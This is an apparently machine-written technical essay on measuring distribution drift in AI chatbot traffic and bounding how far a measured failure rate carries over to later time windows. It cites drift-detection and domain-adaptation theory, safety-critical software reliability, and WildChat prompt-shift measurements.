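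D_W(A) = (1 / P_T(W)) × ∫_W D_t(A) dP_T(t)

This is the average of the D_t over W, weighted by how much traffic arrives at each moment. It satisfies all the conditions, with P_T(W_i) as the mixing weights.

The proof bounds how much a window's probabilities can change when someone moves its edges. Let W₁ be the window with less traffic and W₂ the other, and let δ be the probability of arriving in exactly one of them. Then the two windows' probabilities for any event differ by at most 2δ / P_T(W₁). Adding or dropping 1% of a week's traffic therefore cannot move any share by more than 2 percentage points. This is reassuring for a topic that makes up 10% of the traffic but useless for failures that occur 11 times in 100,000, since one hour of attacks could multiply their rate and still stay well inside the bound.

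The resulting system is constant exactly when the process has no drift. Without drift, every window averages identical distributions, so the averages are all equal. Conversely, if the averages are all equal, the prompt is independent of its arrival time, and by the independence theorem there is no drift.

The other direction is more surprising. Someone who knows only the distributions of windows, and has never counted a conversation, can work out how much traffic arrives when. In the example the three known shares are 5% for weekdays, 10% for weekends and 6.43% for whole weeks. The mixing rule requires a weekend weight λ with

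10λ + 5(1 − λ) = 6.43

which gives λ = 2/7, the weekend's true share of the traffic. If weekend days had half the volume, the weekly figure would be 5.83% and λ would come out as 1/6.

The argument works in general because a mixture of two different distributions has only one possible mixing proportion. A further window may have the same distribution as one of the two, but it cannot match both, so it can always be pooled with one that differs from it. Suppose a public holiday falls on a Wednesday and has a sensitive share of 5%. Pooling it with an ordinary weekday doesn't determine the holiday's weight, because every mixture of 5% and 5% is 5%. Pooling it with the weekend gives 8.33%, which is possible only if the holiday supplies a third of that pool. Each window's relative weight can be worked out in turn from the first one, and rescaling the weights to total 1 gives P_T.

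Multiplying P_T(W) by D_W(A) gives the probability that a prompt is of kind A and arrives during W. In the example, 2/7 × 10% ≈ 2.86% of all conversations are sensitive and come from a weekend. These products determine the joint distribution of prompts and times, which determines the rest of the drift process, namely D_t at every moment except for a set of moments with total probability zero.

This method fails if all windows have the same distribution. For example, if the share is 5% on weekdays, on weekends and over whole weeks, any weekend weight between 0 and 1 fits. Hinder and colleagues add that a constant system may not even have a suitable arrival-time distribution. This matters little to an evaluator, because when traffic doesn't drift, its volume at different times affects the number of failures but not the failure rate R(W).

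The result depends on two conditions. The first is a finite horizon, meaning that a single window contains all the traffic apart from a null window. Without it, the weights might have no finite total to rescale. The second, needed to recover the D_t, is that the prompts and the times form standard Borel spaces, a class that includes the whole numbers, the real line and vectors of real numbers. Ordinary logs meet the second condition because timestamps are real numbers and finite texts can be numbered with whole numbers, so for them only the finite horizon matters.

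The equivalence proved by Hinder and colleagues shows that anyone who processes a drifting stream in windows already relies implicitly on a distribution of arrival times. Several algorithms for detecting drift treat arrival time as one more feature of the data, and the equivalence shows that this choice is not arbitrary. Operators don't need the theorem to learn when their traffic arrives, such as how busy weekends are, because their servers count requests.

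### Recovering the time points in practice

The proofs assume exact knowledge of every window. Hinder and colleagues used artificial data to test how well the original distributions can be reconstructed from a limited number of windows. They generated a distribution over five categories at each moment and a distribution of arrival times, and computed the exact probabilities of the categories in randomly chosen windows. Then they tried to recover the original distributions from those windows alone.

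Their algorithm starts by assuming that traffic is equal at all times. It finds the D_t that best fit the windows under that assumption, then the P_T that best fits those D_t, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Over 500 runs, they scored accuracy by the negative logarithm of the error, which they describe as roughly the number of correct decimals. The algorithm recovered what arrives at each moment (D_t) far more accurately than how much arrives (P_T), with average scores of 29 to 31 for D_t and 3 to 6 for P_T. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries only about 16 digits, so the higher scores can hardly be literal counts of correct decimals.

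This is probably because the weights can be inferred only from differences between windows. These runs had no sampling noise, and with real samples the problem is severe. Suppose an evaluator in the weekday and weekend example estimates each of the three shares from 10,000 separate conversations. The standard error of the weekend weight is then about 0.06, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.40 around the true 0.29. If the weekend share were 5.5% instead of 10%, the error would be about ten times as large, making the estimate useless.

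A second test, in which volume was not at issue, applied overlapping windows to water meters. Hinder and colleagues simulated 12,000 households over 28 days, with about four meter readings a day for each. Each reading gave only the total consumption since the last one, but the readings fell at different times in different homes. From 3,500 households, they reconstructed the typical hourly pattern, including the peaks. Averages over windows can therefore reveal finer detail than any one window shows, provided that the windows start and end at many different times.

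### When an operator checks only a few windows

The theorem does not apply to the weekly figures in the example, where every week has the same distribution and yet the traffic drifts, because seven-day stretches alone are not a window system. If an operator computes rolling seven-day averages, the week that starts on Monday and the week that starts on the following Sunday overlap in a single Sunday. The semi-ring condition makes that Sunday a window too, and its sensitive share is 10%.

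Calendar weeks that never overlap can form a valid system, but only if the model's clock has no unit shorter than a week. The matching drift process then also counts time in weeks. D_t has a sensitive share of 6.43% for every t, and there is no drift. The two definitions agree whenever they use the same clock. They differ when someone uses a few coarse windows to answer a question about moments, as usually happens in practice.

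Gower-Winter and colleagues call this the window dilemma and argue that perceived drift is a product of the windows, not necessarily of the process that generates the data. They are right that the windows affect how large a change looks and whether anyone notices it, but their claim goes too far if it means that the choice of windows can create drift. When all the D_t are equal, every window has the same distribution, so if the distributions of two windows truly differ, the process has drifted. Apart from sampling error, a bad choice of windows can only hide or distort drift, so a finding of no drift deserves more suspicion than a finding of drift.

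Comparing the two halves of a log is a common way to look for change, but it works badly for cycles. In a four-week log that starts on a Monday, each half has a sensitive share of 6.43%. However, Hinder and colleagues proved in 2019 that any process that drifts has at least one moment where the distribution before it differs from the distribution after it. If no such moment existed, the traffic up to any point would have the same distribution as the whole. Subtracting the traffic up to noon from the traffic up to one o'clock would then show that the hour between them has that distribution too. The same would hold for every interval, so there would be no drift. In the four-week log, a cut after the first Friday gives a sensitive share of 5% before and 6.74% after.

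Detectors such as ADWIN, a widely used method with a window of adjustable length, exploit this by trying many cuts. This takes more computing time and raises the risk that one of the cuts shows a difference by chance. Hinder and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 survey that a poorly chosen cut can make drift disappear, but they cite theoretical work suggesting that this is not a problem in practice. That seems reasonable for a cycle of unknown and irregular length. User traffic is a harder case because its strongest cycles last exactly a day and a week, which are also the periods people choose for reports.

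Slow trends raise a different difficulty, because splitting the data into two windows understates the change. In an example by Gower-Winter and colleagues, the mean of a normal distribution climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the data in the middle gives two windows whose means are about 5 apart, half the true distance between start and end. If the sensitive share rises steadily from 5% to 10% over a month, a split in the middle gives averages of 6.25% and 8.75%, and a split just before the end gives about 7.5% and 10%. The difference is 2.5 points wherever the split falls. To see the full 5 points, an evaluator has to leave out the middle and compare the first day with the last.

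Sliding windows show a sudden change at the right size but blur its timing. Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Change Point Detection using Spectral Drift Detection*, analyse the usual method of sliding two neighbouring windows of length l along the stream and recording the distance between them. Suppose the sensitive share jumps from 5% to 10% and stays there, and an evaluator uses seven-day windows. The recorded difference climbs for a week as new traffic fills the later window, peaks at 5 percentage points, then falls back to zero over the following week as new traffic fills the earlier window. The sudden jump therefore appears as a two-week bump that peaks seven days late. If two changes occur less than two weeks apart, their bumps overlap, and the evaluator may see one event, or a rise and a fall that partly cancel.

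Averaging over a cycle can also help an operator who already knows about weekends, because a weekly window averages out the weekend changes and makes a lasting change easier to see. Webb and colleagues measured drift with both daily and weekly windows on a public data set of airline flights. With daily windows, the mix of flights changed sharply from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but much less between weekdays. With weekly windows, there was almost no change between the first two weeks, then a steep rise. Time of day and flight number contributed most to the daily changes, while airports and flight lengths contributed most to the weekly ones.

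Drift in prompts may not be a reliable stand-in for drift in failures, judging by the airline data of Webb and colleagues. They tracked both the mix of flights and the share that arrived on time. Between the early weeks, the mix hardly changed but the on-time share changed substantially. Later, the mix changed a great deal while the on-time share almost stopped changing. They did not have the dates of the flights, so they could only guess at causes such as weather or public holidays.

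### When windows hold limited samples

Even the right pair of windows provides only samples of the traffic. In *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022) divide any comparison of samples into summarising each one, for instance by counting conversations in categories, and then computing a distance between the summaries. They found that the choice of summary matters a good deal, while the choice of distance matters little.

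Hinder and colleagues show that some popular methods, which look at each feature separately, miss certain kinds of drift however much data there is. Suppose that each week half of all conversations are in English and half in Spanish, and one in ten concerns weapons. In the first week all the weapons questions are in English, and in the second they are all in Spanish. The share of each language and each topic stays the same, so a dashboard with one chart per feature shows no change. If the system's safeguards are weaker in Spanish, the failure rate still rises.

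Sample size also limits drift detection. Hinder and colleagues stress in their 2023 survey that no fixed number of observations is enough for every stream, because a small enough change can always go undetected. They therefore require detectors to keep false alarms below a set rate in every stream, and accept that they will miss some drift.

In the weekday and weekend example, an evaluator needs about 430 conversations from each kind of day to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between sensitive shares of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the resulting difference in failures, 10.95 against 20.9 per 100,000, with the same chance and significance level requires about 250,000 conversations from each. A change in prompts can therefore be detectable in samples hundreds of times too small to show its effect on safety.

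Bursts make rare prompts even harder to monitor. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* gives formulas for the chance that a window contains no example of a rare class. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and attacks arrive independently, a window of 30,000 consecutive conversations contains none about 5% of the time. If the attacks instead come in runs of ten on average, with one run starting about every 100,000 conversations, the overall share is the same, but the chance that the window contains no attack rises to about 74%. If the next window then happened to contain a whole run, the two windows would look as different as traffic before and after a real change, even though the process behind them is stationary.

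### An unbounded future

The equivalence holds only over a finite span of time. It covers claims about next month or next year, but not claims about a service for as long as it runs. For those, the two models differ in theory as well.

A drift process requires a probability distribution of arrival times, and no such distribution can give every week of an endless future the same weight. The weights must add up to 1, but equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. A drift process therefore has to give later weeks less and less weight, even if the service stays equally busy forever. A window system can give every week a weight of 1, because its weights are relative.

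Hinder and colleagues note that their model describes more general situations if they drop the finite horizon. They conjecture that it could support a statistical theory of infinite streams, which they leave to later work.

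## What a result from one window implies about a later one

A developer who tested last month's traffic and makes a claim about next month's is reasoning from one window, W, to a later one, W′. The argument has three premises:

1. The failure rate R(W) was low.
2. The system and the grading stay the same, so each prompt fails as often in W′ as it did in W.
3. The traffic in W′ resembles the traffic in W.

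The conclusion is that R(W′) will be low too. Kaur sets out similar requirements for any safety evaluation: enough prompts to separate a real difference from noise, prompts that represent those in deployment, and robustness beyond the prompts tested.

A larger sample supports the first premise. The developer largely controls the second, because it decides when to change the model, the system prompt or the grader. The third depends on users, and W′ hasn't happened yet when the developer makes the claim.

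Some formal guarantees make these premises explicit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives certified limits for judge models. Each limit holds for one combination of answering model, sampling settings, system prompt and prompt distribution. The prompts can be of any kind, and one of the paper's test sets consists of jailbreak attempts, but they must keep coming from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, the evaluator needs a labelled sample from the new one.

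### Why a larger sample cannot replace the third premise

Suppose two systems behave identically except on prompts written in a certain cipher, which the first handles safely and the second always fails. Nobody uses the cipher in W, so even a complete, perfectly graded log of W gives the same result for both systems. If everyone uses it in W′, the first system's failure rate there is close to zero and the second's is 100%. Any method that relies only on data from W, however much there is, has to give both systems the same forecast, so it is badly wrong about at least one of them.

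The second premise, that each prompt still fails as often as before, guarantees little by itself. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* with an example that uses numbered points along a line. The earlier data consist only of odd-numbered points, whose correct label is 0, and the later data only of even-numbered points, whose correct label is 1. The labelling rule never changes. A classifier that always answers 0 makes no errors on the earlier data and gets every later point wrong. Yet each stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of both data sets, and the difference shrinks as the points move closer together, so someone who compared the data sets stretch by stretch would find almost no drift.

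Chat logs have the same weakness, because few long prompts recur word for word. The second premise is about identical prompts, so it is useful only if we also assume that similar prompts have similar failure rates. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary questions. Jailbreaks are the main exception, because attackers search for small changes in wording that turn a refusal into compliance.

An evaluator may also believe the third premise without being sure of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates what earlier evidence is worth in that case. In its example, a self-driving car has completed test scenarios in winter without failure and is about to drive in the same city in summer. Before seeing any data, an assessor is 80% confident for each season that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident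 that summer is no worse than winter. From these beliefs and the winter results, the paper calculates the lowest confidence the assessor could have that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor's prior beliefs and the chosen failure rates limit how far it can raise confidence. These figures come from a worked example, not a real fleet, but the levelling-off is general, because collecting more data from the first window does not remove doubt about whether the second is like it.

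The third premise needs a precise definition before anyone can calculate with it. Researchers have proposed several, which differ greatly in what they require and in how much can be inferred from them about rare failures.

### A limit on the total variation distance

Let δ be the total variation distance between the traffic in W and in W′. To turn the old mix of conversations into the new one, it is enough to replace a share δ of them. In the worst case, none of the removed conversations would have failed and all the new ones do, so

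R(W′) ≤ R(W) + δ

R(W′) − R(W) is the sum of f(x) × (D_W′(x) − D_W(x)) over all prompts x. Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is at most δ, which it reaches when f(x) is 1 wherever D_W′(x) > D_W(x) and 0 elsewhere. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves the same inequality for false alarms in a tool that screens documents for AI-written text.

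*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a well-known version of this bound for classifiers. It has an extra term for changes in the correct labels, which in a safety evaluation would cover changes in behaviour or grading. It is looser than the bound above because its distance is twice the total variation distance.

In the running example, the sensitive share rises from 5% to 10%, so δ = 0.05, or 5,000 per 100,000. The bound is 5,010.95 failures per 100,000, while the true rate is 20.9. To guarantee a rate below 20 by this method, the evaluator would need δ to be at most 0.00009, so the two windows could differ in no more than 9 of every 100,000 conversations.

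The bound is loose almost entirely because it allows the replacement conversations to fail every time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) bounds the error from using substitute traffic by the distance times the largest possible loss. If no prompt fails more than 200 times in 100,000, the bound in the example falls to 10.95 + 0.05 × 200 = 20.95, almost exactly the true value. But R(W) is only an average, so it can't establish that limit for every prompt that might arrive, including prompts nobody has tested.

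Ben-David and colleagues note that the distance also can't be estimated accurately from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a distance that considers only events that some classifier in a chosen class can pick out. An evaluator can estimate this new distance by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. The more mistakes the classifier makes, the closer the two windows are. Their bound on the later error is the sum of four terms: the earlier error, half the new distance, a margin for sampling, and λ, the lowest combined error that any one classifier in the class achieves on both windows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds in this field generally take this form, and that estimating the last term usually requires some labelled data from the later distribution.

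These bounds suit classifiers that err on several percent of cases. For rare failures, the sampling margin alone is too large. It is about 2,300 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, given a million ungraded conversations from each window and one of the simplest classes of classifier, those that compare a single number with a cutoff.

### A limit on how much more common any prompt becomes

A bound that multiplies works better for rare failures than one that adds. Suppose that no prompt is more than c times as common in W′ as in W, so the density ratio is at most c. Then

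R(W′) = sum of f(x) D_W′(x) ≤ sum of f(x) × c D_W(x) = c R(W)

In the running example, sensitive conversations become twice as common and ordinary ones slightly rarer. With c = 2 the bound is 21.9 failures per 100,000, only 5% above the true rate of 20.9. If the system fails a hundred times less often, the bound falls by the same factor.

The price is that c has to hold for every prompt on which the system might fail. Knowing the average ratio is much less useful, as Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, make it possible to calculate. They prove a family of bounds with a setting α that shifts the emphasis from the average ratio to the largest one. At α = 2, a failure rate satisfies

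R(W′) ≤ √(d₂ × R(W))

where d₂ is the average density ratio over the later traffic. In the example d₂ is 0.9 × 0.947 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.053, so on average the prompts in W′ are only 5% more common than they were in W. The bound is nevertheless 1,074 failures per 100,000, because the square root turns a rate of one in 10,000 into one in 100. At α = 10 the bound is 40 per 100,000, and as α grows without limit it approaches 21.9.

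Much of this looseness is unavoidable. Mansour and colleagues also construct a case in which later traffic raises the failure rate nearly as much as a given average ratio permits. If the system always fails on certain prompts and never on others, the prompts it fails on could become 22 times as common without pushing the average ratio above 1.053, which would bring the failure rate to about 240 per 100,000.

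Engineers of safety-critical software have worked with density ratios under another name. They call the distribution of inputs the operational profile. The international standard IEC 61508 assumes that tests follow the same profile as later use. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, engineers tested the protection system, which shuts down the reactor in an emergency, on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000.

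Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how far such a claim still holds when the profile changes. They divide the emergencies into classes and assume that no test fails. If the profile in use matches the one in the tests, the upper bound on the probability of failure, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of tests. If it doesn't, the bound is multiplied by at most the largest ratio between a class's share in use and its share in the tests.

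In the worked example, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. One class made up 0.2% of the tests, or six tests. If it grows to 10.2% of later use, its share is 51 times its share of the tests. The bound then rises to about 5%, as if only 59 of the 3,000 tests counted. An exact calculation gives a slightly lower bound of 4%, about 40 times the original.

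The remedy takes little effort if engineers apply it in advance. When Bishop and Povyakalo add 300 tests of the rare class, a tenth of the original total, the worst case falls to 2.2 times the original bound. With 300 extra tests for each of the five classes, the original bound still holds after any shift of up to ten percentage points in a class's share. A safety evaluator could similarly oversample rare but dangerous kinds of conversation. The extra tests would protect the estimate against later changes in traffic, though they would not make it much more precise for current traffic.

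Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, had earlier applied the idea to program code, assuming that each line is equally likely to contain a fault. If a program has two branches of equal length and 99% of the tests run through one of them, a switch to even use of both raises the bound by a factor of 17. If the tests had used both branches equally, a switch to 99% use of one would not raise it. This version doesn't carry over to a language model, which has no separate branches for recipes and for weapons. An evaluator has to divide the prompts into classes instead, and the boundaries between classes are much less clear than those between branches of a program.

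### Reweighting by kind of conversation

An evaluator who knows the mix of conversations in W′ can estimate the new rate instead of bounding it. Let r_k be the failure rate measured in W for conversations of kind k, and p′_k the share of that kind in W′. The estimate is

R(W′) ≈ sum of p′_k × r_k

In the running example, this gives exactly the true rate of 20.9. The evaluator has to sort the later conversations into kinds but doesn't have to grade them. If the evaluator graded a random sample of a million conversations from W, the 95% interval around 20.9 runs from about 17 to 25. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 50,000 sensitive conversations in the sample, which contain only about 100 failures.

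The estimate is right only if each kind of conversation fails as often in W′ as it did in W. That can stop being true when the mix of conversations within a kind changes, even if the system handles every prompt as before. Suppose half the sensitive conversations in W were about self-harm and failed 100 times in 100,000, while the other half were about weapons and failed 300 times in 100,000. If all the sensitive conversations in W′ are about weapons, the true rate is 30.9 per 100,000, not the estimated 20.9.

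Reweighting can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the sensitive share doubles because of a popular history series, and the additional conversations are harmless questions about medieval swords that fail once in 100,000. The true rate is still 10.95, so the old estimate was right and the reweighted one is nearly double the true rate. An evaluator with only the graded data from W and the shares from W′ can't distinguish this case from one where reweighting helps. Ben-David and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for learning. Some pairs of tasks have indistinguishable data, but reweighting greatly improves the trained classifier in one and badly damages it in the other.

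Finer categories reduce the problem but leave fewer failures in each. If the evaluator in the example split the sensitive conversations into 100 equal-sized categories, each would contain about one failure on average, too few to estimate a failure rate.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how reweighting performs on CLINC, a public collection of requests to a digital assistant. The tested system may decline to answer when it isn't confident enough. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of the traffic, the precision of the old confidence rule fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting brought it back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another test, the correct outcomes changed while the inputs stayed the same. Reweighting had no effect there, because the ratios between old and new input frequencies were all 1.

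The method also needs the shares in W′. The evaluator can calculate them from the logs once W′ is over, but before then has to forecast them, which still requires predicting how users will behave.

### A limit on drift per step

The theory of learning under drift assumes that consecutive distributions D_t differ only slightly. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) bounds the loss at the next step by the average loss over past steps, plus the average distance from each past distribution to the next step's distribution, plus terms for sampling error. The distance is the discrepancy, which is the largest change in average loss between two distributions for any model in a given class. When an evaluation covers one fixed system, the class contains only that system, so the discrepancy is the change in its failure rate.

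If the rate changes by at most Δ per week, then the rate j weeks before the target week is at most jΔ away from the target. Averaging over the last m weeks gives

next week's rate ≤ average of the last m weekly rates + Δ(m + 1)/2 + sampling margin

Suppose the sensitive share in the running example moves by at most half a percentage point a week, which makes Δ about 1 failure per 100,000. The evaluator grades 100,000 conversations each week. The table shows how much to add to the average measured rate, in failures per 100,000. The sampling margin is at 95% confidence and uses the standard error at a rate of 10.95.

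| Weeks averaged | Sampling margin | Drift margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| 52 | 0.9 | 26.4 | 27.3 |

Four weeks of data give a better bound than one week, but a year gives a worse bound than a single week, because the limit on drift allows the oldest weeks to have been very different. Mohri and Muñoz Medina stress that such bounds should not be expected to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Their own sampling term, which holds for any bounded loss, would be 194 per 100,000 for four weeks of this data instead of 3.2.

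A claim about a more distant week needs a wider margin, because each additional week adds another Δ. If the sensitive share rises by half a percentage point a week, it goes from 5% to 10% in ten weeks, and the bound rises from 10.95 to 20.9, the figure in the running example.

Finding Δ is difficult. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) notes that earlier theory either requires knowing the amount of drift in advance or assumes several samples from each distribution. A service with heavy traffic has many conversations from each week, so it can measure past changes. But any limit on future changes is still an assumption, and a single product launch or news event can make it false.

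Newer methods need no advance knowledge of the drift. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate the latest value in a noisy series with wavelets, which split the series into changes at different time scales and discard those small enough to be noise. They prove that, for 64 weekly rates at 95% confidence, the error is at most about 83 times what a well-chosen averaging window would achieve. For the weekly samples above, the guaranteed maximum error would be 34 per 100,000, three times the rate itself, even if the rate had never changed. The method may be far more accurate in practice, but its guarantee is too weak to certify a rare failure rate. The guarantee also covers only the most recent week, so the evaluator again needs a limit on how much the rate can change before applying the result to the next one.

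### Treating the weeks as exchangeable

Another approach treats the weekly failure rates as exchangeable, which means that every order of the same rates is equally likely. Rates that are independent and have the same distribution are exchangeable. This approach makes no assumption about the size of any change.

Suppose an evaluator has measured 12 weekly rates from samples of equal size and asks whether the next will be higher than all of them. If the 13 rates are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the chance that the thirteenth is higher than all the others is at most 1/13, or 7.7%, and ties can only lower it. The rates can vary for any reason, including temporary faults in the system, as long as they remain exchangeable.

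The guarantee is modest, because bringing the chance down to 5% takes 19 earlier weeks, and 1% takes 99, nearly two years. The same limit applies in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which certifies safety checks for AI agents that use tools. With n labelled examples, a check that must let through violations less often than about 1/(n + 1) blocks everything.

The guarantee also weakens quickly for longer periods. By the same symmetry, the chance that at least one of the next four weeks exceeds the previous 12 can be as high as 4/16, or 25%, and for the next 12 weeks it can be 50%. A new record can also exceed the old one by any amount. The 7.7% is an average over all the histories that might have occurred. The evaluator cannot tell whether the 12 measured weeks were unusually quiet, and if they were, the true chance of a higher rate is greater than 7.7%.

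A trend completely violates the assumption of exchangeability. If the true rate rises every week and the samples are large enough to show it, each week sets a new record. Changes without a direction can violate it too, because user behaviour carries over from one week to the next. If each week's rate is the previous one plus a random step, equally likely to go up or down, the chance that the thirteenth rate exceeds all earlier ones is 16%, about twice the chance under exchangeability. Daily rates violate the assumption for a simpler reason, which is that the days of the week always come in the same order.

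Only measurement can show how large these movements are in real traffic, but one kind of change, however small, makes most of these approaches fail.

### When a new kind of conversation appears

Suppose that in W′ 1% of conversations are of a kind that did not occur in W, perhaps because the developer has connected the system to a new tool. The system fails on 5% of them. Everything else stays in its old proportions. The failure rate per 100,000 is then

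0.99 × 10.95 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 60.84

More than 80% of failures now come from 1% of conversations. The next table compares each approach's result here with its result in the running example, again per 100,000.

| Assumption | Sensitive share doubles (true rate 20.9) | New kind appears (true rate 60.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Known total variation distance | At most 5,011 | At most 1,011 |
| Known largest density ratio | At most 21.9 | No bound |
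| Known shares of each kind | 20.9 | No estimate |
| At most half a point of drift a week, for ten weeks | At most 20.9 | Assumption fails |
| Exchangeable weeks | No figure for the rate | No figure for the rate |

The density ratio has no upper limit because the new kind of traffic had zero share in W. Reweighting fails because nobody has measured the failure rate on the new kind. Only the total variation distance still gives a bound, and it is the same nearly useless bound as before. Exchangeability could still hold if new kinds had been equally likely to appear in any earlier week, but a tool that stays in use changes the traffic in every later week.

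A partial repair sets the unfamiliar traffic aside. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) does this for random changes to a model's input: it applies a density-ratio bound inside a region that it can describe, and adds the whole probability of falling outside it. For traffic the formula is

R(W′) ≤ c R(W) + ε

where ε is the share of later traffic that W did not cover and c is the largest density ratio for the rest. In the example c = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, which gives 1,011 per 100,000 once more. The formula shows where the uncertainty lies, which is useful, because an evaluator who has identified the new kind can test it directly. A hundred conversations of that kind would reveal at least one failure with 99.4% probability.

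A kind of conversation that is missing from a sample may still exist in the traffic. If none of a million sampled conversations is of the new kind, its share in W could be up to 3 in a million at 95% confidence. Growth from that share to 1% is a density ratio of about 3,300. The bound c R(W) is then finite, but more than a third of all conversations could fail without exceeding it.

Safety evaluators have a harder problem than the nuclear engineers, because chatbot users keep introducing new kinds of requests. Designers of a reactor's protection system work from a fixed list of possible incidents and can run a few extra tests for each. Bishop and Povyakalo estimate that 50 very rare classes of incident would need at most 250 extra tests, compared with 4,600 for the main claim.

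### From a window's average to every moment

Total variation, density ratios and reweighting compare the mean distributions of two windows, so they require only the window-based definition of drift. They make precise the premise that D_W′ is close to D_W, and their conclusions are about R(W′), an average over the whole later window. Under the time-point definition, the absence of drift across both windows would imply the much stronger result that the failure rate is the same at almost every moment and in every window.

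A low average limits how much traffic can meet a high rate. R(W′) is the traffic-weighted average of R_t, the failure rate under D_t. Suppose a share s of the traffic arrives when R_t is more than k times this average. That traffic contributes more than s × k × R(W′) to the average, and its contribution can't exceed R(W′), so s must be below 1/k (Markov's inequality). For example, if the monthly rate is 10.95 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the month's traffic arrives when the rate exceeds 109.5 per 100,000.

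In the earlier example of a month with one day of alarming news, that day's rate was 68.66, about 6.3 times the monthly average of 10.95. By Markov's inequality, up to 16% of the month's traffic, or four whole days, could have had a rate that high. If traffic were spread evenly over the 30 days, the same average could also come from less than five minutes in which every conversation failed, with no failures during the rest of the month.

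A similar limit applies to any part of the window. If a stretch V inside W′ receives a share s of the traffic, no prompt can be more than 1/s times as common in V as in W′ as a whole, so the density-ratio bound gives R(V) ≤ R(W′)/s. If traffic is even across the month, the rate is at most 30 × 10.95, or about 329 per 100,000, on any one day and at most 7,884 per 100,000 in any one hour. As the stretch gets shorter, the limit rises until it no longer constrains the rate.

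To bound the failure rate at every moment of W′, an evaluator has to assume something about the traffic at every moment. This assumption can be a limit on the density ratio here too. If no prompt is more than c times as common at any moment of W′ as it was in W, the failure rate never exceeds c R(W). In the month with the alarming news, the sensitive share peaks at 34%, which is 6.8 times its usual 5%. That gives a limit of 74.5 per 100,000 at every moment of the month, not far above the actual peak of 68.66. But the evaluator would have had to foresee the peak to set this limit, whereas a claim about the monthly average required only that the sensitive share average 5% over the month.

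## How much prompts and attacks have changed over months

A developer may assume that no kind of conversation will more than double, or that no kind's share of traffic will change by more than half a percentage point a week. Whether such limits are reasonable depends on how much real traffic has changed in the past. The public evidence is mainly chat logs that volunteers shared and usage statistics that AI companies publish.

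### A year of prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a method they call LENS to measure how prompts changed over about a year. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum started from a version without toxic conversations and kept the first prompt of each English conversation, which left about 479,000 prompts. They sorted these by time and split them into 12 buckets with equal numbers of prompts. They call the buckets months, though a bucket covers less calendar time when the service was busy.

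This selection removes much of what a safety evaluator would want to see. Sensitive conversations cause most of the failures in the running example, and a filter for toxic content would probably remove many of those conversations. The restriction to English also matters more now than it did then, because more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

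To compare two samples of prompts, Seegmiller and Preum used several measures, of which MAUVE separated real shifts from chance most clearly. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A clustering program groups prompts with similar numbers. Each sample then becomes a list of shares, P for the earlier prompts and Q for the later ones.
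3. For each λ between 0 and 1, the program forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. It calculates how far P and Q each diverge from R, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when one list gives substantial shares to groups that are rare in the other.
4. It rescales both divergences so that 1 means no difference, and plots one against the other for every λ. The area under the curve is the MAUVE score.

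Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score close to 0. Each comparison over time used 1,000 prompts from one month and 1,000 from all the months up to an earlier date. The 64 comparisons averaged 0.54, and scores fell as the time gap grew. Random samples from the whole period, which differ only by chance, averaged 0.96.

If traffic contained only two kinds of conversation, a score of 0.54 would require one of them to grow from roughly a quarter of the traffic to three quarters. Real prompts fall into many more groups, and a change in length or style can move a prompt to a different group even when its topic stays the same.

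By the same calculation, the MAUVE score is about 0.998 when the sensitive share in the running example rises from 5% to 10%. That is closer to 1 than the average score for two random samples, so a drift alarm based on MAUVE would not go off even though the failure rate nearly doubled.

Other measures of the same prompts showed different amounts of change. BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences, fell from 0.57 for random samples to 0.24 for samples separated in time. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was nearly the same for both.

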